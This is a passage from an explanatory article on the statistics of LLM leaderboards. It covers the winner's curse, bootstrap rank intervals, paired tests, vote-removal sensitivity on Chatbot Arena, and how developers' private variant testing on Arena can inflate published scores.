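The average is easy to manipulate because a perfect score on one hard task can make up for small deficits on many others. Under mean win rate, a perfect score is worth no more than a narrow first place, and a strong rival loses little because it only drops from first to second on that task. Under pairwise majority, coming first on half the tasks is always enough. The medians of 29 and 12 are half the tasks, rounded up, so at least half the models needed that maximum.

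Models already near the top can reach first place by training on fewer subjects. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could rank first under the average by training on five subjects or fewer. These three include the existing leader, which needs no training. Under mean win rate, only the existing leader could rank first with five subjects or fewer.

Finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is computationally hard in general under Borda count and mean win rate. But standard software found exact answers for both benchmarks, so this difficulty offers little protection.

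Mean win rate can be manipulated by adding models, which the calculation doesn't show because it kept the list of models fixed. A developer could enter an extra model that beats a rival on some tasks but never beats the developer's main model. This would lower the rival's win rate and might change the winner. In 2025, HELM's maintainers chose average scores instead of mean win rate for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. They explained that mean win rate depends on which models are compared and that small differences in scores can have a large effect on it.

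### Checks on a combined ranking

If a leaderboard uses Borda count or mean win rate, an evaluator can remove each model in turn, recalculate the ranking, and record every pair that changes order. For 50 models, this takes 50 recalculations and no new tests. If removing a model from the bottom of the table changes the winner, the leaderboard should report the order of the top two as unresolved. Removing models one at a time can miss the effect of a group, such as ten variants from the same developer, so the evaluator should also remove each developer's models together. *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, measures this kind of sensitivity.

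To search for cycles, the evaluator can check every set of three models. A leaderboard with 20 models has 1,140 such sets. Some cycles will appear by chance. If three measures ranked three models at random, about one set in 18 would form a cycle, so 20 models would produce about 63. With votes, a cycle means little if one of its majorities is 51–49, since a few more votes could reverse it. Daynauth and colleagues applied a standard test for cycles to both their datasets and found no statistically significant inconsistency. Cycles may be more common when AI models judge, since *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) notes that recent studies frequently find them in such judgments.

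An evaluator can sometimes still choose a model when there is a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* recommends first checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, the evaluator can report the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, then choose from that group by the criterion that matters most, such as accuracy. This group was smaller than the full set of methods on 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets where no method beat every other.

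Finally, the evaluator can combine the same results by average score, mean win rate and pairwise majority, and publish all three winners. If the winners differ, a faulty metric may be the cause. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles in its data, and Bradley–Terry, Borda count and a majority-based rule gave identical rankings on a clean subset of its metrics. It therefore recommends checking the metrics before concluding that the rules really disagree. If the metrics are sound, readers can choose a rule by purpose: average score if large leads matter, mean win rate if they want a model that places well on most tasks, or pairwise majority if they are choosing between two particular models.

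## Telling a real lead from luck

The wrong model can come first even when an evaluator chooses the tasks fairly, marks them correctly and combines the scores by a sensible rule. A benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions, and any sample suits some models slightly better than others. The model at the top is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions for oil leases, where the winner was often the company that had most overestimated the amount of oil.

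### How much luck adds to the top score

Suppose ten equally good models would each answer 78% of all possible questions of some kind correctly. On a test of 500 such questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.85 percentage points. Any one model's score is about as likely to be too high as too low. The highest of the ten is almost always too high, because it is too low only if all ten are. If the models' results are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 1,000.

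The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner should therefore score about 1.54 × 1.85, or 2.9 points, above its true 78%. The last-placed model should score the same amount below 78%, so the scores of ten identical models would span almost six points. The winner's overstatement grows slowly, from about 1 point with two identical models to 4.6 points with 100.

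Real models' results aren't independent, because models tend to find the same tasks hard. If a test happens to contain many easy tasks, every score rises, which doesn't help one model overtake another. Let ρ be the correlation between any two models' results on the same task. Luck that all the models share then accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance in each score, and only the remaining 1 − ρ affects who wins. For ten equal models,

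expected overstatement = 1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, this comes to about 1.3 points.

The winner's curse almost disappears when one model is clearly better than the rest. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models on 500 tasks. When the models' true success rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winning score was about 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true rates were 50% and 60%, the winning score was less than 0.01 points too high on average.

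### What separate error bars leave out

A 95% confidence interval around a score is valid for a model chosen before the test, but readers pick out the leader because its score was high. If ten models all have a true score of 78% and their measured scores are independent, the interval around the top score misses 78% about 22% of the time instead of 5%, because any of the ten could have come first by luck.

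Separate intervals also ignore the fact that the models answered the same tasks. If two models each have a standard error of 1.85 points, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap between them reaches 7.3 points. But the standard error of the gap itself is

√( s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B )

where s_A and s_B are the two models' standard errors. With a correlation of 0.8, this is only 1.2 points, so a gap of 2.3 points is enough to order two models that the evaluator chose to compare in advance. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two models are tied.

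*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) recommends a paired test for this reason. It also reports that models with non-overlapping intervals often don't differ significantly in such a test. With ordinary intervals at the same confidence level, this shouldn't happen unless the test corrects for multiple comparisons, because the standard error of the gap between two models is never larger than the sum of their standard errors, s_A + s_B.

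### Ranking the models again on resampled tasks

Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's curse directly from a benchmark's per-item results. They use a bootstrap, a method that imitates new tests by drawing repeatedly from the tasks in the old one. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, each a model combined with the software that runs it as an agent. The procedure has five steps:

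1. Draw 268 tasks at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some tasks come up more than once. Keep all 173 results for each task, which preserves the correlation between entries.
2. Rank the entries on the drawn tasks.
3. For the entry now in first place, subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks. The difference shows how much this draw flattered it. Do the same for every other place.
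4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each place.
5. Multiply each average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500. Subtract the result from the published score at that place.

The number 268 is 500 to the power of 0.9, rounded down. The standard bootstrap would draw 500 tasks, but it relies too heavily on small gaps in the original table, some of which are due to luck. Smaller draws add enough noise to outweigh those gaps. In a simulation modeled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Correcting with smaller draws left an error of 0.21 points, compared with 0.46 for the standard bootstrap.

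In a snapshot of the real leaderboard from February 2026, two entries tied for first place at 79.2%. By the method's estimate, both scores were 0.9 points too high and should have been 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

That doesn't prove those seven rises were luck. The previous leader's score was probably inflated too, so some of the inflation cancels out in the difference between the two scores. The 0.9-point estimate is also for the 2026 table, not for the table as it stood at each rise. Still, a new record by less than a point is weak evidence of progress unless a direct comparison of the two entries supports it.

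Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The estimated overstatement at the top ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. It was largest on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which compared 81 models on 50 tasks, and smallest on WildBench, which has 988 prompts.

### Rank intervals and tiers

The same resamples show how often each entry takes each place. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified took 30.5% and 29.0% of the first places, and the third entry took 26.4%. These percentages describe how the order varies between draws of 268 tasks, not the probability that each entry is truly the best.

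To compute an entry's rank interval, Xu and colleagues drop the best 10% and the worst 10% of the places it took and report the range that remains. Both leaders have an interval of 1 to 6, and the third entry has one of 1 to 7. Ranks are less certain further down, where the two entries tied for ninth each have an interval of 5 to 21.

The method forms tiers by starting at the top of the table and adding entries as long as all their rank intervals share at least one place. On SWE-bench Verified, the intervals of the first 13 entries all include sixth place, so these 13 form the leading tier. The leading tier contained more than one entry on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. The team proposes that leaderboards publish a report called RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), which shows the corrected scores, rank intervals and tiers beside the raw ranking.

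The size of a tier depends on the evaluator's choices. With 95% rank intervals instead of 80%, the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 entries to 24, and with 99% intervals it grows to 29. It shrinks to four if the resampling keeps all tasks from the same software project together. That grouping hardly changes the estimated overstatement for first place, which rises only from 1.12 points to 1.16, so the correction to the top score is more robust than the count of 13. (The tied leaders' 0.9 points is lower, apparently because they share the corrections for first and second place.) The last entry in one tier and the first in the next may also be very close, so a tier boundary doesn't prove a gap between them.

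### Tests and limits of the correction

Xu and colleagues tested their correction by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, 200 times. They ranked the models and applied the correction on one half, then scored the same models on the other half, which wasn't used to choose the winner. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. Errors on the full benchmarks should be smaller, because halving the number of tasks makes the winner's curse about 1.4 times as large.

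The improvement varied by benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the mean error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, it fell from 7.83 points to 3.22. On the airline tasks of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the raw score was 4.35 points too high and the corrected score was 1.59 points too low.

The mathematical guarantee requires strong assumptions, including that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that the list of entrants is fixed. The models must also fall into groups whose members have exactly the same true score, with a clear gap between groups. The team calls these exact ties an idealization. When real gaps are about as large as the noise, the correction can leave some bias or remove too much. Even in the two-model simulation with a ten-point gap, the correction removed 0.18 points although there was almost nothing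 to correct.

The method also assumes the recorded results are valid, so it can't detect broken tasks like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, or correct for the extra luck a developer gains by testing several private variants and publishing only the best.

The same theory gives a rule for how many tasks a benchmark needs. If the overstatement on N tasks is about δ/√N, keeping it below a target ε requires

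N ≥ (δ/ε)²

For SWE-bench Verified, δ is about 1.12 × √500, or 25. Keeping the expected overstatement below 1 point would take about 630 tasks, below half a point about 2,500, and below a tenth of a point about 63,000. These figures assume the same entrants and kind of task, and would be too low if many more entries of similar strength joined the top of the table.

### A confidence set of winners

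Someone choosing a model may not need the full ranking, only a list of models that could be the best. A confidence set of winners contains every model that the data can't rule out as the true best, at a stated error rate. With a 5% error rate, the set includes the true best model in at least 95% of repeated tests.

One way to build this set is called multiple comparisons with the best. The evaluator compares each model with all its rivals and keeps it in the set unless a rival leads it by more than a margin that luck could explain. The margin has to allow for every rival's chance of being lucky. To estimate it, the evaluator can resample the prompts many times, using the same prompts for all models, and record how far the gaps between models move from their original values.

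For ten models that each score about 78% on 500 tasks, with a correlation of 0.8, the margin is about 2.8 points. If the leader scores 80%, any model above 77.2% stays in the set. Testing all 45 pairs of models would require a gap of about 3.7 points, because more comparisons create more chances for a false result. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (Painsky, 2025) gives the growth in the number of pairs as one reason all-pairs tests often fail to identify a best model.

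Painsky defines the best algorithm as the one most likely to win on a future dataset, but his solution has the same form. With many datasets, he keeps every algorithm whose share of wins is within

2z √( p(1 − p) / n )

of the leader's, where p is the leader's share, n is the number of datasets, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the leader won 30 of 100 datasets, the margin would be 18 percentage points, so any algorithm that won at least 12 would remain a candidate.

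*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, used data calibrated to six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. When it resampled the prompts, the model with the highest score was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. It then applied a statistical method called multiple comparisons with the best. The 95% confidence sets for the best model contained between 8 and 35 models.

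A figure near 0% may matter little to someone who just needs a good model. If 20 models differ by no more than a tenth of a point, the leader will rarely be the true best, but its true score will be at most a tenth of a point below the best. These results are a strong reason not to announce a single best model, but they don't show that the leader is a poor choice.

### What paired comparisons can settle

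Comparing two models on the same items can give stronger evidence of a real lead than their separate error bars suggest. The usual paired test for right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test, considers only the items on which the models differ. Suppose model A gets 15 more items right than model B on a 500-item test. If A alone was right on 30 items and B alone on 15, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. If A alone was right on 75 and B alone on 60, the lead is the same, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. A published table of scores would look the same in both cases, so readers need the per-item results to tell them apart.

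*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with each other on four benchmarks. Across the 40 comparisons, the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired test. Kotawala counts a gap as resolved if the benchmark has enough items to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time, which is stricter than ordinary statistical significance. All 23 gaps above 5 points met this standard, compared with six of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points and none of the seven gaps of 2 points or less.

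The number of questions needed to separate two close models depends heavily on how correlated their results are. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, the second led the third by 1.7 points. Their results had a correlation of 0.93, so about 780 questions would have been enough to resolve the gap. The fifth led the sixth by 1.9 points, but their correlation was 0.45, so resolving that gap would have taken about 5,800 questions. Four of the nine neighboring pairs remained unresolved even with all 12,032.

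Large gaps usually pass these tests, but one on MMLU-Pro became doubtful when Kotawala allowed for the grouping of questions by subject. The fourth model led the fifth by 6.6 points, and 432 questions would have been enough to confirm the lead if they were all independent. But because much of the lead came from particular subjects, it would have taken 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. The fourth model was clearly better on this mix of subjects but might not be on another.

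### Checking the table while the test is running

Evaluators often look at results before a test is finished and stop once the order seems clear. Each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real lead. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reports simulations in which six equally good models answered 2,000 items. Standard 95% rank intervals were wrong in fewer than 4% of runs when the researchers looked once, but in 30% to 51% of runs when they looked 200 times.

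Khosravi and Huo's alternative stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. For each pair of models, the software tracks an imaginary gambler who bets, on each test item, that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model isn't better, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large fortune is evidence that the first model is better. To test an ordering of the models, the software takes the gamblers who couldn't expect to make money if that ordering were true. It rules the ordering out once their average fortune reaches 20 times what they started with. It then reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on. In the same simulation, this method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

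The method can also save money, because the evaluator can stop testing a model once its position is clear enough. With 395 models on MMLU, identifying the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation. Among the 20 highest-scoring models, the method had confirmed half of the true pairwise orderings by halfway through the evaluation and 99% by the end. The 99% applies only to the order on these questions, which is known once the models have answered them all, and not to the order on new questions.

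### Two votes out of 57,477

First place on a leaderboard that ranks models by votes can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

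In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets matter because more surprising votes have a larger effect in the Bradley–Terry model. A model rated 300 points above its opponent should win about 85% of the time, so a loss lowers its rating nearly six times as much as a win raises it.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ratings. Every reversal they report is therefore real, but their search may miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also reverse the ranking.

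| Data | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

This sensitivity is different from sampling error. A confidence interval describes how much a rating would vary between random samples of votes, while Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes in one fixed sample. When they removed 1% of votes at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials on Chatbot Arena and in every trial on the other datasets in the table.

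Looking for the worst case is a severe test, because there are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from 57,477. When two models are almost level, removing some pair is likely to reverse them. Basketball ratings based on more than 100,000 games also changed after the removal of 17. The finding therefore mainly suggests that the lead is very small, and doesn't prove that the votes are bad or that the wrong model is leading. An AI judge considered both of the Chatbot Arena votes unusual, but the operator shouldn't delete them for that reason, because the search looked only for votes that had hurt the runner-up. The leader may have had unusual losses too.

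MT-bench was the most robust of the AI leaderboards. The researchers suggest that its expert voters and 80 carefully written questions may explain this, though it also compares only six models. Using confidence intervals to assign ranks made Chatbot Arena somewhat more robust, but removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the senior author, Tamara Broderick, says that if a model's lead depends on two or three votes, users can't expect it to outperform its rivals consistently in practice.

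### What to do with a tie

When a test can't separate two models, their order is uncertain. Treating "no significant difference" as equality leads to contradictions, because model A may be too close to B to call, and B too close to C, while A is clearly better than C. *What Comes Next?* (2026), which compares 32 systems for continuing illustrated stories, therefore does not form tiers by linking systems that are too close to call. It still finds a clear difference between two larger groups, as the 12 systems built on three large models beat the other 20 in all 240 comparisons between the groups. A reader can often rely on a difference between groups even when the order within each group is uncertain.

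The reader should then ask how large the difference between the tied models could be. If A leads B by 1 point and the standard error of the gap is 1.2 points, the 95% interval runs from about a 1.3-point lead for B to a 3.3-point lead for A. If even a 3.3-point lead wouldn't matter for the intended use, the reader can choose by price, speed or privacy.

If the difference between tied models would matter, the reader can test them again on new items, preferably from the work the models will do. New items also remove the winner's curse, because nobody used them to pick these models. For two models that score about 78% and whose per-item scores have a correlation of 0.8, detecting a true gap of 2 points 80% of the time takes about 1,350 items. Detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 5,400.

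Test items used to choose a model can still help a team decide whether to replace it. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a team that picks the best of several models on a test set and later trains an updated version. The old model's score is probably inflated, which makes the update's gain look smaller. Reusing the items therefore protects against a false upgrade, though it may also hide a small real improvement. Reuse also needs fewer new runs, because the old model's answers are already on file. With 256 new runs, the team gets 256 paired comparisons on the old items but only 128 on fresh ones, where it must run both models. The protection is guaranteed only if the team fixed its plan for the update without using the test set. If it trains several updates and keeps the one that scores highest on those items, the new model's score is also inflated by luck,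 and the protection can fail.

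## Accounting for models tested in private

Readers can correct for luck in the top score of a table if they know how many models were tested. A developer can hide part of that number by testing several variants of a model privately and publishing only the best one's score. The table then shows one entry even if the developer tested ten or twenty variants, so any correction based on the published entries is too small.

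### A better model or a luckier score

A developer that picks the highest-scoring of several variants gains in two ways. The winner may be better than the other variants, in which case it will keep that advantage when new people vote on it. It may also have had a lucky run of votes, and that luck won't repeat when new people vote.

Let T be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings and s the standard error of each measured rating. If both follow a normal distribution, the best score exceeds the variants' average true rating by the sum of two amounts:

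real gain = c × T² / √(T² + s²)

luck = c × s² / √(T² + s²)

Here c is how far the best of N random draws lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten variants and 2.25 for 50. Singh and colleagues put the standard error on Arena's scale at about 347/√n after n votes for a model that meets equally strong opponents. After 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points. The table uses this error for identical variants (T = 0) and for variants with T = 20, Singh and colleagues' example value.

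| Variants tested | Luck if all are identical | Real gain if T = 20 | Luck if T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

Luck matters most when the variants are nearly the same. When they differ a lot, most of the gain is real, meaning that Arena's voters would keep preferring the chosen variant. However, it may be no better at tasks those voters never ask for.

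Private testing can also change which developer leads. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer whose variants were weaker on average tested several and overtook a stronger developer that entered only one. The leaderboard has ordered the two published models correctly if the winning variant really is better than the rival's entry, but the result is poor evidence about which developer generally builds better models.

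### Private variants on Arena

Singh and colleagues studied private testing on Arena by combining records of about 2 million contests with leaderboard tables from January 2024 to April 2025. The tables cover 243 public models from 42 developers. Arena's published data leaves out private variants, so they also collected 5,864 contests from the website between January and March 2025. Their program asked the models "Who are you?" This question doesn't affect the ratings, because Arena discards votes from contests in which a model reveals its identity.

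The answers suggested that Meta was testing 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google was testing ten and Amazon seven. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. The team found no private variants from academic labs.

These counts are estimates. For some of Meta's variants, the team had only one or two answers, and a model can misidentify itself. Test systems from Arena's own team, for example, replied that they were ChatGPT. The true numbers could be higher, since the team couldn't identify the developers of 14 other private models.

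Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. In March 2025 they used the company's access to enter two copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The gap was ordinary noise, but a developer that published only the higher score would still have benefited from it.

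The team also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in Cohere's own tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so at least part of the gap was probably real.

The paper's figures for the simulated gain are harder to use because even its latest version gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. An appendix is clearer because it separates luck from real differences between variants. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, it gives a gain of 18 points if the variants are identical and about 56 if T = 20.

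Both appendix figures are somewhat too high because their formula, √(2 ln N), gives an upper limit for c instead of its average. The table's method gives 14 and 47 points. Singh and colleagues describe the larger figure as bias that more votes would not remove. It would remain, but mainly because about 43 of the 47 points are a real difference between the chosen variant and the average one.

### Unequal data and withdrawn models

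Private variants also give a developer more data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt visitors send the model, while one whose model runs on another company's servers may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights but restrictive licenses received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

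Some of this imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On one day in January 2025, a private Google variant appeared in 52 (34%) of the 152 contests the team collected. The highest daily rate for any model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab, was 3.4%. Picking each developer's highest day exaggerates the rates, especially for developers with many models, but chance can't explain a tenfold difference. Appearing more often narrows the margin of error in a model's rating and gives its developer more prompts to learn from, but it doesn't by itself raise the rating.

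To test whether those prompts help, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. The copies answered 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a test built from Arena conversations, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% without Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The paper's much-quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%.

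On MMLU, the general knowledge test, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the training improved results on Arena-style tests specifically. But MMLU doesn't measure how well a model handles open-ended requests, so some of the improvement might carry over to other conversations. Repeated prompts strengthen the case that the copies learned Arena's particular questions. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

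Arena also stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 public models as "silently deprecated", meaning that they had almost no contests in March and April 2025. Arena's official list of retired models had 47 names. The two counts add up to more than 243, so some models must be in both groups. The paper's breakdown by license implies that about 170 models disappeared without notice and that most of the others were on the official list. Open models made up 64% of the silent withdrawals.

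Withdrawing a model can distort the ratings of those that remain, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that old and new votes measure the same strengths. But visitors' prompts change over time. The share not in English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at other languages would gain from this shift only if Arena kept showing it.

In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through changed the order of the other three. However, the team simulated an extreme change in requests, which raised the withdrawn model's chance of beating one rival from 10% to 80%. The simulation shows that withdrawals can reorder a leaderboard, but not how often this happened on Arena.

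### Arena's reply

Arena's operator, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected to the simulated gain of 100 points because the researchers had drawn ratings from a normal distribution whose spread they chose themselves. The objection is right, since the gain depends almost entirely on how much the variants differ, and nobody outside Meta or Google knows how much theirs did.

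LMArena estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and called it minimal. That is close to the 14 points in the table and not far from the 18 in the paper's appendix, so the two sides roughly agree on the size of the gain. An 11-point lead matters very little to someone choosing a chatbot, because the higher-rated model would win only about 52% of contests. But in September 2026 only two points separated the top two models on Arena, so 11 points of luck could easily decide first place.

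LMArena also argued that the luck fades as new people vote. It does, but the speed depends on whether the rating still counts the old votes. Suppose a variant enters the leaderboard with 3,000 private votes and 11 points of luck. If the rating keeps those votes, it is still about 6.6 points too high after 2,000 new ones (11 × 3,000 / 5,000), and reducing the error to 1 point would take 30,000 new votes. If the operator calculates the rating from new votes only, the luck disappears at once. Arena used to announce a model's score once it had 2,000 votes counted from the start of testing, so a model could enter the leaderboard with a score based entirely on votes from its private test.

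The reply pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores gave no evidence of different ability. That is correct, but the experiment tested whether a developer could benefit from noise, and overlapping margins don't prevent that.

LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as its systems could handle, under a policy public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the charge that LMArena shut Cohere out. But Singh and colleagues say they learned only after contacting LMArena in November 2024 that some developers were testing multiple variants. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that all developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that its earlier policy had not made this clear.

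Equal access to private testing wouldn't solve the problem. If every developer published its luckiest score, all the scores would be too high, and the developers that could test the most variants would gain the most.

LMArena also objected that the 112% gain came from an AI judge on ArenaHard, not from votes on Arena. This does limit the claim, although ArenaHard's rankings normally match Arena's closely. LMArena also said that open models made up 40.9% of Arena's contests, not 8.8% as the paper had claimed. The latest version of the paper resolves most of this difference by counting the two kinds of open model separately, since their shares add up to 38.6%. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice still gives the leading developers more data.

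### The Llama 4 version that Meta didn't release

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 exposed a different fault, in which a public model appeared to have a rating that another version had earned. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the Llama 4 model at the top of Arena wasn't Llama 4 Maverick, the one Meta released to the public. The conference abstract by Singh and colleagues puts the Arena model second.

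The score may have accurately measured the model that Arena tested, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Neither more votes nor an adjustment for the 27 variants would have corrected this. The only remedy is to test the released version under its own name. In its reply, LMArena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 entry unless nobody had checked that the versions matched.

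### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. LMArena (2025) revised its policy on 27 May 2025, about a month after the paper appeared, and adopted some of them in part:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy of May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private variant's score permanently | Arena gives private results only to the developer, which may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, but a "provisional" label if a developer tested more than ten in parallel |
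| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Retirement depends on newer versions, price and score |
| Show the pairs whose results are most uncertain | New models get five times the standard weight, and the top ten get three times |
| List all retired models | A public list from 15 June 2025 |

The provisional label stays until the model has 2,000 votes from after its release. It marks the most extensively tested models, but a developer can get most of the possible gain from luck without triggering it. If the variants are identical and each gets 3,000 votes, the best of ten will score about 10 points too high on average, and the best of 50 about 14. Even with a limit of three variants, the best would score about 5 points too high.

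LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, from July 2025. This is probably the most useful change. If the data includes the date of each vote, anyone can recalculate a model's rating from the votes cast after its release, which would remove the luck of the private test. The data wouldn't show how many variants the developer had tried, because LMArena labels models that never reached the public table "anonymous".

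Arena now sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than triple the December figure. The money comes from selling AI labs and other companies detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's users. These sales give Arena a financial reason to keep large developers satisfied, and they give paying labs more information about what Arena's voters like. They aren't evidence that payment affects the public ranking.

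### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

An outsider who doesn't know how many variants a developer tested can't calculate the right correction. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden variants would be enough to make the published lead unconvincing.

Suppose a developer tested k variants, none of them truly better than a particular rival, and published the best score. Let z be the published lead divided by its standard error. For a single model, z above 1.645 would be enough at a 5% error rate. With k variants, the chance that at least one would lead by z or more is at most

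p(k) = 1 − E[ Φ( (z − H√r) / √(1 − r) )^k ]

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. H stands for luck that affects all the variants' leads, and E means averaging over its possible values. The important quantity is r, the correlation between the leads of any two variants:

r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / ( 2(1 − ρ_b) )

where ρ_w is the correlation between two variants' scores and ρ_b the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. These correlations describe how the scores would move together if the evaluator drew new test items.

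If r is 1, the variants all share the same luck, so testing 27 of them gives no more chances of a lucky lead than testing one. If r is 0, each variant adds a separate chance, so a lead of 2.61 standard errors, which would arise by luck 0.45% of the time with one variant, would arise 11.5% of the time with 27. Real variants fall in between. With ρ_b at 0.5, Yang and Chen found that 27 variants required the same lead as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how alike the variants were.

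Because outsiders don't know that either, the method produces a curve instead of a single number. For each assumed correlation, the sensitivity curve shows the largest k at which the lead still passes the test. This is the curve for the top model's lead over its nearest rival on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, after an allowance for error in the other inputs:

| Lowest correlation between two variants' scores | Hidden variants the lead survives |
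|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 30 |
| 0.99 | at least 100 |

Yang and Chen use the lowest correlation between any two variants because an average could hide an unusual variant. If 19 variants are nearly identical and one is very different, the average correlation is high, but the different one still gives the developer another chance of a lucky score.

This lead would survive a search over 27 variants only if the two least similar variants had a correlation of at least 0.849. In the 12 families of related models that Yang and Chen measured on the same leaderboard, the least similar pair had a correlation of at most 0.79. In three families of 20 variants that they trained themselves, it was only 0.42 to 0.45. The lead would therefore probably not survive a search as large as Meta's on Arena. That doesn't mean that its developer ran such a search, and a lead that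 fails the test may still be real.

### One small benchmark, most of the noise

The method gives the wrong answer if the evaluator measures the correlation on a different score from the one the leaderboard uses to rank models. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 items, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. When they pooled all the items, the correlation between variants was about 0.90, which would make hidden testing look almost harmless. But a leaderboard that weights the benchmarks equally ranks models by the average of the two scores, and the correlation between those averages was only 0.46.

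GSM8K is the reason. It has only 8.6% of the items but supplied about 91% of the noise in the average, measured as variance. If V₁ and V₂ are the variances of a single item's result on the two benchmarks, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items, then

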